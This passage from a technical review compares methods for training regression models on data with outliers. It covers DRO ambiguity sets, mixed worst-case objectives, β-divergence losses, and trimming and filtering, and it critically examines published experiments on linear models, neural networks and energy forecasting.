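Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, offer a different explanation. They prove that the set combining Kullback–Leibler divergence with total variation is the smallest set that contains the clean distribution with the required reliability. If DRO is still too cautious with this set, a careless choice of set cannot be the cause.

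Yet even the smallest set is very large. With a total variation tolerance of η, it includes every distribution that keeps a share 1 − η of the sample's weight and puts the rest on any single point. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case loss is therefore infinite for every model. It remains infinite even when η is zero, because the Kullback–Leibler part alone allows a share 1 − e^(−r) of the weight to be anywhere, or about 1% at r = 0.01.

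Chan and colleagues trace this to making no assumptions about the clean distribution. If any distribution is possible, a distant point may always be genuine, so discounting it is never justified. Removing outliers only makes sense if the clean distribution belongs to a family that rarely produces such points.

Suppose 90% of the targets in a very large sample are normally distributed around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 10% are all 100. A user who allows for 20% contamination and assumes nothing else cannot put any limit on the clean mean. A user who knows that the clean targets are normal with a standard deviation of 1 can restrict the set to such distributions, which leaves only means between about 1.6 and 2.4. The worst case over this set gives a prediction of 2, while the ordinary average is 11.8. The objective is still a minimum of a maximum, but it no longer favours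 the outliers.

For a broad class of bell-shaped distributions with an unknown centre, Chan and colleagues prove that the restricted DRO set is never wider than a confidence interval built from Huber's 1964 estimator. A pessimistic method can therefore match a classical robust one. The result also qualifies the 2017 optimality theorem, which required reliability under every possible distribution and so ruled out useful assumptions.

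This explanation shifts the difficulty to justifying the assumed family of distributions. If the clean data have heavier tails than the family allows, the method will treat genuine extremes as errors. The comparison with Huber concerns the centre of a distribution, not a regression model. The restricted problem may also be harder to solve, because a mixture of two normal distributions is usually not normal, so the set is not convex.

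Chan and colleagues also criticise the optimistic objective of Jiang and Xie. They accept that it suppresses large losses, but object that its only justification is that it resembles estimators already known to work.

### Mixing the worst case with the average

A simple remedy is to minimise a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss:

(1 − θ) · (average training loss) + θ · (worst-case loss)

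At θ = 0 this is ERM and at θ = 1 it is DRO. Tsang and Shehadeh show that it is itself a DRO problem, whose ambiguity set contains the mixtures (1 − θ)·P̂ + θ·Q for every Q in the original set. The trusted distribution here, P̂, is the sample.

For linear regression with the absolute loss, the worst case is the average loss plus r times a penalty, so the mixed objective is the same as DRO with radius θ·r. Mixing changes reweighting DRO more. In the ten-target example with squared loss and a worst share of one fifth, θ = 0.5 puts 30% of the weight on the wrong target, and the prediction is 31.4, between ERM's 11.8 and CVaR's 51.

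Tsang and Shehadeh prove that the minimum of the mixed objective is a concave function of θ, so it tends to rise fastest near ERM. In this example, the minimum rises from 864 for ERM to 2,401 for CVaR, and three quarters of that increase has occurred by θ = 0.5. A loss estimate halfway between the two requires a θ of about 0.29.

Under mild assumptions, some θ provably gives an unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable loss. ERM's estimate is too low on average because it fits the noise in the sample, and the estimate from a large enough worst case is too high, so some θ in between gives an estimate that is correct on average. This result does not guarantee more accurate predictions, and the correct θ depends on the unknown distribution.

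Mixing gives little protection against bad training data, because every outlier keeps at least a share 1 − θ of its original weight. The formula for the set looks like Huber's mixture model, which adds foreign points to a clean distribution, but this set mixes other distributions into a sample that is already contaminated.

### Averaging over the set

Bertsimas and Ma replace the worst-case loss with the average loss over all the changes the set allows. For squared loss and a single input, changing the input by u changes the residual by −β·u. If positive and negative changes are equally likely, the terms linear in u cancel in the average, leaving the original squared loss plus β² times the average of u², which is the ridge regression objective.

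In the slope example, suppose input errors are spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4. The average of u² is then 0.053, and averaging over these errors gives a fitted slope of 1.90, almost the same as the worst-case slope for r = 0.1. Compared with using the worst-case slope for r = 0.4, averaging reduces the loss of accuracy on clean data from 0.19 to 0.01, but it also removes more than half of the protection. The worst-case error at r = 0.4 is 3.11 with averaging, compared with 2.95 for the worst-case slope and 3.24 for ERM.

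Bertsimas and Ma compared averaging with the worst-case approach on ten public regression data sets, using four kinds of random noise at six strengths. Averaging had a mean squared error 0.4% to 0.9% lower than the worst-case approach. In simulations, this advantage shrank as the number of training points or informative inputs grew.

Such a small difference is expected, because the two methods can produce the same models. The worst-case version minimises the root of the squared error plus a penalty on the length of β, and ridge regression squares both terms. Any ridge solution also solves the worst-case problem for a suitable penalty weight, so the gain must come from how each method's weight was chosen.

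Bertsimas and Ma also derive ridge weights directly from the noise model, and report that these beat cross-validation by 0.6% to 0.8%. One of their formulas seems to be wrong. For noise whose total size is at most ρ, they give a weight of 1/k, where k is the number of inputs, but the average works out at about ρ²/k. Since they tested values of ρ up to 0.3, their weight was at least 11 times what the noise model implies, so the good results for that case cannot be evidence for the derivation. All the tests used random, bounded noise, so they don't measure how well the method handles gross outliers.

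### Limiting the weight of rare extremes

A limit on the Wasserstein distance restricts how much probability the adversary can move and how far, but it doesn't restrict the factor by which a small probability can grow. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026) show the effect on power system planning in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*. In their small example, electricity demand is 1, 1.5 or 2 on ordinary days and 4 on an extreme day, which has a probability of 1%. If the distance is limited to r = 0.15, the adversary can move 7.5% of the probability from 2 to 4, a distance of 2. This makes the extreme day 8.5 times as likely and raises the recommended extra capacity from 0.5 to 1.5.

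Their remedy measures the distance between distributions as a weighted sum of the Wasserstein distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence depends on the ratio of new to old probabilities, so it heavily penalises multiplying a probability by a large factor. In the small example, the probability of the extreme day rises only to 4.8%.

They then used ten years of weather and demand data to plan wind, solar and storage capacity for a five-node test network, and tested the plans on later, held-out days. Both versions used the same historical scenarios and a 95% confidence level for the radius.

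| | Wasserstein | With the Kullback–Leibler term |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case probability of the extreme day (2.2% in the data) | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Storage in the plan (MWh) | 55.5 | 27.7 |
| Worst-case total cost (million yuan per day) | 0.832 | 0.717 |
| Cost on normal test days (million yuan per day) | 0.160 | 0.146 |
| Unserved demand on extreme test days (MWh per day) | 166.4 | 165.2 |

In the held-out tests, costs on normal days fell by about 8.5% and reliability on extreme days did not get worse, so the additional caution had no benefit on this network. These tests are better evidence than the 13.8% fall in worst-case cost, which is not in itself a saving because the two versions take the worst case over different sets.

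The new version offers somewhat less protection. It includes only scenarios already in the data, and it would protect less well if extreme days became as common as 15%. It is also slower, and on a larger network of 118 nodes the solution time rose from 1,309 to 3,626 seconds.

For regression with bad training data, this remedy only reduces the harm. Extreme days in the power study are real events that deserve some extra weight, but a typing error deserves none. With the setting Shen and colleagues chose, the extreme scenario still has 3.4 times its original probability. Even when the Kullback–Leibler term dominates completely, the multiple falls only to about 1.6, so a wrong record in the same position would still count for more than it does in ERM.

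## What happened when neural regression models were trained on corrupted data?

Pallage and Lesage-Landry's one-hidden-layer network, described earlier, predicted fairly well when trained with Wasserstein DRO on heavily corrupted data. However, it was often not the most accurate model, and ordinary regularisation sometimes did just as well. In separate tests without DRO, networks trained to ignore points with very large residuals mostly stayed close to their clean-data accuracy, even when 30% of the training points were wrong.

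### Four functions with planted outliers

Pallage and Lesage-Landry generated data from four functions so that they could control the amount of corruption and know the correct outputs. The McCormick, Picheny–Goldstein–Price, Keane and Ackley functions are standard tests for optimisation software, and all are too irregular for a linear model to follow closely. The first two have two inputs, and Keane and Ackley have four in this study. For each function, they drew 2,000 points and used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They added Gaussian noise to the training and validation data but kept the test data clean.

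They also needed outliers that were clearly unlike the genuine data, and found few published ways to add them to regression problems. Their procedure accepts a candidate outlier only if adding it gives a dataset that differs by more than a set threshold from the one obtained by adding another genuine point. They measure the difference by the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both datasets onto many random lines and averages the Wasserstein distances along them. On a single line, swapping one of 1,000 points for another 50 units away gives a distance of 0.05, so a higher threshold forces the outliers further out. Each check accounts for the outliers already added, so that new ones do not form a pattern. The corruption therefore resembles scattered recording errors, unlike the coordinated outliers in Fang and colleagues' linear regression tests, which all fitted the same wrong model.

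The robust network had five rivals:

- the same convex network without a penalty
- the same network with a Lasso or ridge penalty
- linear regression with a Lasso or ridge penalty
- linear regression with Wasserstein DRO
- a deep ReLU network with four layers and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training

Every model used the absolute loss, and the mean absolute error on the validation data decided its settings.

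| Where the outliers were | Robust network | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the training data, none in validation | Lowest error on Ackley, similar to the penalised and deep networks on the rest | Linear models did poorly |
| 10%, spread over training and validation | Low error, but not always the lowest | Nonlinear models did best |
| 40%, spread over training and validation | Low error, but not always the lowest | Linear models became competitive, and the deep network did badly |

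Pallage and Lesage-Landry mainly compare the models on a normalised scale, which gives 0 to the best model on each function and 1 to the worst. This scale hides the size of the differences, so three models with errors of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 would score 0, 0.5 and 1. One very large error also pushes the other models' scores towards 0. On the McCormick function with 40% outliers in both sets, the deep network's error was so large that the robust network's result looked good, although the plots of absolute error showed it was mediocre.

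The best evidence for DRO comes from the Keane function. When 40% of the training data were outliers and the validation data had none, the convex network without a penalty was the only model to fail. With 40% outliers in both sets, the convex networks with Lasso and ridge penalties also failed, and both did worse than the linear models. Even at its worst, the robust network was about as accurate as linear regression.

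### What the comparison can show

Every model used the absolute loss, so the tests cannot show how much of the resistance came from the loss and how much from the penalty. The loss alone may account for a lot of it. Suppose every outlier has ordinary inputs and a target far above the clean ones. With plenty of data, a suitably smooth model trained with the absolute loss learns to predict the median of all the targets at each input. With 40% outliers, this median is the 83rd percentile of the clean targets, only about one standard deviation of the noise too high. With 10% outliers, it is 0.14 standard deviations too high.

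With Euclidean distance, the robust and ridge penalties both depend only on the length of β, so it is not surprising that ordinary regularisation came close. As in the linear case, any ridge solution therefore solves the robust problem for some r, apart from details such as the treatment of the intercept. The other options differ, since the robust penalty can use the largest coefficient, while the Lasso uses the sum of the coefficients' sizes.

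The search for the penalty weight may also explain a gap between the two methods. Pallage and Lesage-Landry searched the same range for both, from about 0.0003 to 2.7, but their formulas add the robust network's penalty to the average loss and the conventional network's penalty to the total loss. If their code follows these formulas, the heaviest conventional penalty was equivalent to a weight of only 0.002 on the average loss with 1,200 training points. The conventional version may have failed on the Keane function because the search never reached a strong enough penalty.

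The deep network's erratic results are also hard to interpret. Pallage and Lesage-Landry gave it only 100 tuning trials because it took much longer to train, while every other model got 400. It also had five settings to tune, and the robust network had three. They say that the deep network often did very well, but that its random training does not guarantee a good model within 100 trials. That is a fair practical objection to deep networks, but it does not show that a well-tuned one resists outliers poorly.

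The linear models probably became competitive because the validation data were corrupted too. A flexible network can follow individual outliers, and this may not show up in a validation score dominated by other outliers. A linear model with four inputs has only five coefficients, so it can't follow individual outliers whatever settings the user picks. Pallage and Lesage-Landry suspect that when the validation data were clean, tuning on them let the nonlinear models recover from bad training data.

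They expected the robust network to fall short of the lowest error because DRO is "conservative by definition", perhaps more so than other kinds of regularisation. The experiments do not test this explanation. The search allowed an r of 0.0003, which makes the penalty almost vanish, so the network did not have to be conservative. None of the experiments used clean training data, which would have shown how much the penalty reduces accuracy when the data contain no errors. The validation data may instead have led to a poor choice of r.

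Despite these objections, the tests still show that a flexible network needs some kind of penalty when 40% of its training data are outliers. The DRO penalty is a fairly safe choice, since the robust network did no worse than a linear model even in its worst case. The tests do not show that DRO protects better than a well-tuned conventional penalty, and they do not compare it with trimming or with a loss that ignores distant points. Pallage and Lesage-Landry also appear to have used only one data set per function in each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

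### Forecasting energy use in Montréal

For a practical test, Pallage and Lesage-Landry forecast the hourly energy use of 16 non-residential buildings in Montréal. The inputs were the weather, the time of day, the day of the week and a marker for weekends and holidays. They trained each model on 12 weeks of data, predicted the following week, then moved the training window forward by a week and repeated the process. They used the first year and a half of data for tuning and the last year for testing. They limited tuning to 15 trials per model because a utility may need to maintain thousands of such models and cannot take long over each.

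The robust network had a lower mean absolute error than a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model common in this field, on 10 of the 16 buildings. The two models had similar root mean squared errors. Linear regression with Wasserstein DRO consistently did better than linear support vector regression, which was the worst model overall.

The network won on 10 of the 16 buildings, which is weak evidence that it is better. If the two models were equally good and the buildings were independent, the network would win on at least 10 about 23% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the buildings share the same weather and are in the areas of three adjacent substations, so they are not independent. The error measure also favours the network, which was trained on the absolute loss, while the Gaussian process assumes normally distributed noise and so behaves more like a model trained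 on squared loss.

The forecasts are even weaker evidence about DRO as a defence. The comparison did not include the same network without the robust penalty, so the network's flexibility or its loss function could explain the result. Nobody knows how many of the training readings were wrong. The test readings came from the same meters and may contain the same faults. If they do, a model that had learned those faults would score better.

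The study also tested a version of the robust network constrained to predict non-negative energy use at every training point. The table gives the total number of negative predictions across all buildings in the test period.

| Model | Negative predictions |
|---|---|
| Robust network with the constraint | 1,431 |
| Robust network | 2,277 |
| Gaussian process | 2,404 |
| Robust linear regression | 3,495 |
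| Linear support vector regression | 4,625 |

The constraint removed more than a third of the robust network's impossible forecasts without a noticeable loss of accuracy. It could not remove them all, because it applies only at the training points. If a faulty meter records negative energy use, a constraint like this is a more direct defence than a larger r, because it prevents the network from fitting the negative value.

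### Steadier but less accurate

The stability tests mentioned earlier also measured accuracy. Pallage and Lesage-Landry varied the number of neurons and the penalty weight, using the energy efficiency data set and another on the strength of concrete. They added no errors to either. A larger radius made the networks more stable, but the most accurate networks had many neurons and a small radius. On the energy data, a network with many neurons and a medium radius was both fairly accurate and fairly stable.

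This agrees with the theory that worst-case training brings little benefit on average when the data are good. The conventional penalties produced the same pattern, and Pallage and Lesage-Landry conclude that their method acts as a regulariser. Some networks were unusually unstable for their size, including one with six neurons on the concrete data. Because the same sizes were unstable under every penalty, they suspect the cause was the random vectors that set the neurons' on-off patterns. Those vectors were identical in all the tests, and no choice of r would correct an unlucky draw of them without also affecting accuracy.

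Steadiness is also not the same as resistance to bad training data. A network that predicts the same wrong value everywhere is perfectly steady.

### A loss that discounts distant points

The DRO penalty limits how far a network can bend towards an outlier but does not reduce the outlier's pull on the fit. The method in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (Ghosh and Jana, February 2026) reduces that pull by giving less weight to outlying points. It assumes that the errors on clean data follow a known type of distribution, usually the normal one, and treats points as outlying if they would be very unlikely under it.

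The β-divergence measures how much two distributions differ. At β = 0 it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with normal errors, minimising it amounts to ordinary training with the squared loss. For β above 0 and normal errors with standard deviation σ, the training loss is, apart from a constant,

(σ√(2π))^(−β) · { 1/√(1 + β) − ((1 + β)/β) · average of exp(−β·tᵢ²/(2σ²)) }

where tᵢ is the residual of the i-th point. (This β is a single number that the user chooses, not the list of coefficients in earlier formulas.) For a given σ, training tries to make the average of the exponentials as large as possible. A point's pull on the prediction is then proportional to

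t · exp(−β·t²/(2σ²))

Under the robust loss with parameter β, a training point with a small residual has about the same influence on the fit as it would under the squared loss. Its influence peaks at a residual of σ/√β and then falls towards zero. At β = 0.3 the peak is at 1.8σ, and a point with a residual of 5σ has only 2% of the influence it would have under the squared loss. Reweighting DRO instead gives a point more weight as its loss grows.

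In the typing-error example, the prediction was 1 with the absolute loss and 0.67 with the Huber loss. With β = 0.5 and σ = 2, the wrong target of 20 had a weight of about 10⁻¹¹, so the prediction was 0, the average of the other four values.

The loss can also reject a leverage outlier. With the nine points at (1, 2), the outlier at (20, −20), β = 0.5 and σ = 1, the average exponential is 0.9 at the correct slope of 2 and 0.19 at the wrong slope of −1. The loss is therefore lower at the correct slope, whereas the absolute loss is lower at the wrong one. But the loss also has a local minimum very close to −1, so gradient descent reaches 2 from a starting slope of 0 but stays near −1 if it starts there.

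Ghosh and Jana alternate between improving the network's weights with 100 passes of a standard gradient method, holding σ fixed, and finding the best σ for the new residuals. They calculate the first σ from the median absolute deviation of the initial residuals, which a few outliers cannot distort much. They prove that, under certain conditions on the weight updates, the loss never rises from one round to the next and the process approaches a point where the slope of the loss is zero, which need not be the global minimum.

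### Influence and breakdown

Ghosh and Jana study two classical measures of robustness. One is the influence function, which gives the rate at which an estimate changes when a tiny share of contamination is added at a particular target value. For any β above 0, the influence of a wrong target on the network's weights and predictions has an upper limit, however extreme the target is. Under the squared loss, this influence grows in proportion to the residual.

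The absolute loss also has bounded influence, but its influence levels off as the error grows, while under the β-divergence it falls back to zero. For extreme inputs, the guarantee holds only if the rate at which the prediction changes with the weights also stays bounded. In a ReLU network this rate can grow with the size of the inputs, so bounded influence for wrong targets does not ensure bounded influence for leverage outliers.

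The second measure is the breakdown point. Ghosh and Jana prove that it is 50% for every β above 0 and up to 1, compared with zero for the squared loss. They describe this as one of the strongest global guarantees available for neural regression. Its assumptions are demanding:

- The inputs are correct, and only the targets are contaminated.
- The network can represent the true function, and the clean errors follow the assumed distribution.
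- The wrong targets move off towards infinity, so moderate errors are not covered.
- The estimate is the exact minimiser of the loss, calculated from the full distribution of targets at each input.

The last assumption rules out the main danger with a flexible network, which is usually trained on only one target for each input. The loss is lowest when every residual is zero, so a network that can fit every point would also fit the wrong targets if training found the exact minimum. Any protection must then come from how training proceeds. Points far from the network's predictions affect training so weakly that the network may settle on a fit to the other points without ever moving towards the distant ones.

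### Tests with up to 30% contamination

The simulations cover seven functions, with 1,000 data sets for each combination of function and contamination level. Ghosh and Jana corrupted 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training points and tested the networks on fresh data with ordinary noise but no outliers. The table gives the average mean squared error on the test data for three of the functions. Tukey's loss is flat beyond a cut-off, so it also ignores distant points.

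| Training loss | Simple curve: clean | Simple curve: 30% | Three bumps: clean | Three bumps: 30% | Seven inputs: clean | Seven inputs: 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.0118 | 0.3872 | 0.0048 | 0.2300 | 2.78 | 23.31 |
| Absolute | 0.0124 | 0.0170 | 0.0052 | 0.2201 | 2.12 | 14.41 |
| Huber | 0.0120 | 0.0376 | 0.0044 | 0.2244 | 2.24 | 16.59 |
| Tukey | 0.0128 | 0.0139 | 0.0066 | 0.0126 | 13.67 | 7.17 |
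| β = 0.1 | 0.0118 | 0.2914 | 0.0042 | 0.0913 | 2.55 | 19.21 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.0121 | 0.0218 | 0.0045 | 0.0080 | 2.16 | 3.10 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.0127 | 0.0128 | 0.0058 | 0.0098 | 2.38 | 4.00 |

The simple curve has one input and 401 training points, and the network has 16 parameters. The contamination replaces the noise in a target with an error that averages 2. If 30% of the targets are wrong, squared loss learns a curve about 0.6 too high. This should add 0.36 to the mean squared error, and the actual increase was 0.375. With absolute loss, the curve should move up by only about 0.05, which should add 0.003 to the mean squared error, and the actual increase was 0.005. Absolute loss therefore resists label outliers about as well in a small network as in a linear model.

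The three-bumps function was tested with leverage outliers. Its clean inputs lie between −1 and 1 and its values between 0 and about 1, while the corrupted points have inputs between −10 and 10 and targets that average 10. The absolute loss was hardly better than the squared loss, and at 10% contamination it was slightly worse. With β = 0.3, the error rose only from 0.0045 to 0.0080. Every model in the main tests of Wasserstein DRO used the absolute loss, so this failure matters for DRO too. A strong penalty might have reduced the damage, but the simulations did not include one.

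In the seven-input problem the outliers are again label outliers, but the network has 2,011 parameters for only 200 training points. With the absolute loss, 30% contamination added 12 to the test error, whereas it would have added about 0.1 if the network had learned the median of the targets at each input. The network fitted at least 70% of its training points almost exactly, with a trimmed training error of 0.025 even though the noise has a variance of 1. It therefore had enough freedom to fit the wrong targets as well. With β = 0.3 the trimmed training error was also low, at 0.14, but the test error reached only 3.1. This supports the idea that weakening the pull of outliers during training can protect a network that could have fitted every training point.

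Giving less weight to points far from a network's predictions can also prevent the network from learning. With Tukey's loss and clean data, the error on the seven-input problem was 13.7, close to the 14.5 that a network would get by predicting zero everywhere. This probably happened because many initial residuals were so large that the loss was nearly flat, which left only small gradients for training. The β-divergence method reduces this risk by basing its first σ on the initial residuals.

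### Choosing β

The right β depends on the amount of contamination, which the user rarely knows. At β = 0.1 the method failed badly with 30% contamination on all three functions in the table, and on a rapidly oscillating curve its error rose from 0.013 to 0.116 with only 20% contamination. Under the breakdown theorem, the breakdown point is 50% for both β = 0.1 and β = 1, so the theorem is a poor guide to accuracy when outliers lie at a finite distance.

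The estimate of σ probably explains the failure. At the simple curve's true σ of 0.1, with β = 0.1, a residual of 2 would have a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. But if the outliers inflate the estimate to 1, the same residual has a weight of 0.82. The network's fit then moves towards the outliers, which increases the residuals of the clean points and helps keep the estimate high.

A large β also gives less weight to clean points with moderately large noise, which can make the fit less accurate. On the oscillating curve without contamination, the error was 0.0164 with β = 1 and 0.0126 with the squared loss. With β = 0.3 it was 0.0131, and it rose only to 0.0140 at 30% contamination. Like DRO, the method therefore loses some accuracy on clean data, but at β = 0.3 the increase in error was small in these tests, and on some functions the error fell.

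Ghosh and Jana recommend choosing β by cross-validation with a trimmed mean squared error. They did this on three real data sets, leaving out the largest 20% of the test errors. The table gives the trimmed errors, multiplied by 100 for airfoil noise and house prices.

| Data set | Squared | Absolute | Tukey | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.145 | 0.126 | 0.114 | 0.113 (β = 0.3) |
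| Concrete strength | 14.04 | 11.63 | 12.08 | 10.95 (β = 0.5) |
| Boston house prices | 0.172 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.144 (β = 0.3) |

The best β lowered the error by 16% to 22% compared with the squared loss, and by 6% to 10% compared with the absolute loss. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the same scores were used to select β and to report its accuracy, which gave it an advantage over losses tested with a single setting. Ghosh and Jana infer from the results that the data contain outliers, but a trimmed score can also favour a model that fits rare but genuine cases poorly. The simulations are stronger evidence because the corrupted points are known and the test score includes every clean point.

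### Trimming and filtering

The simulations also included two trimming methods, least trimmed squares and its counterpart for absolute loss, but the results give little evidence of what trimming can achieve. On the oscillating curve at 30% contamination, least trimmed squares had the same error as ordinary squared loss, 0.4102. Those two methods also had identical scores on all three real data sets. The adaptive rule that set how many points to drop seems to have kept nearly all of them. A method that left out the worst 30% might have done far better.

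An alternative is to remove suspicious points before training. In *Contributions to the Trustworthy Machine Learning Pipeline*, a master's thesis that also presents the robust network, Pallage (2025) proposes a filter based on the sliced Wasserstein distance. The filter reverses the idea used to plant outliers in the four test functions, so that it finds points that do not belong with the rest. To save computing time, the thesis offers two approximations, one that filters smaller versions of the data set in parallel and one that uses Euclidean distance.

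Filtering outliers before training could complement the DRO penalty, since removed outliers cannot affect the fit. Filtering does not require a fitted model, so a bad first fit cannot distort it, but it also cannot use residuals. A filter that removes points far from the rest of the data may therefore keep a flat with an ordinary floor area and a wrong price that would be plausible for another flat. It may also remove a correct record of an unusually large flat.
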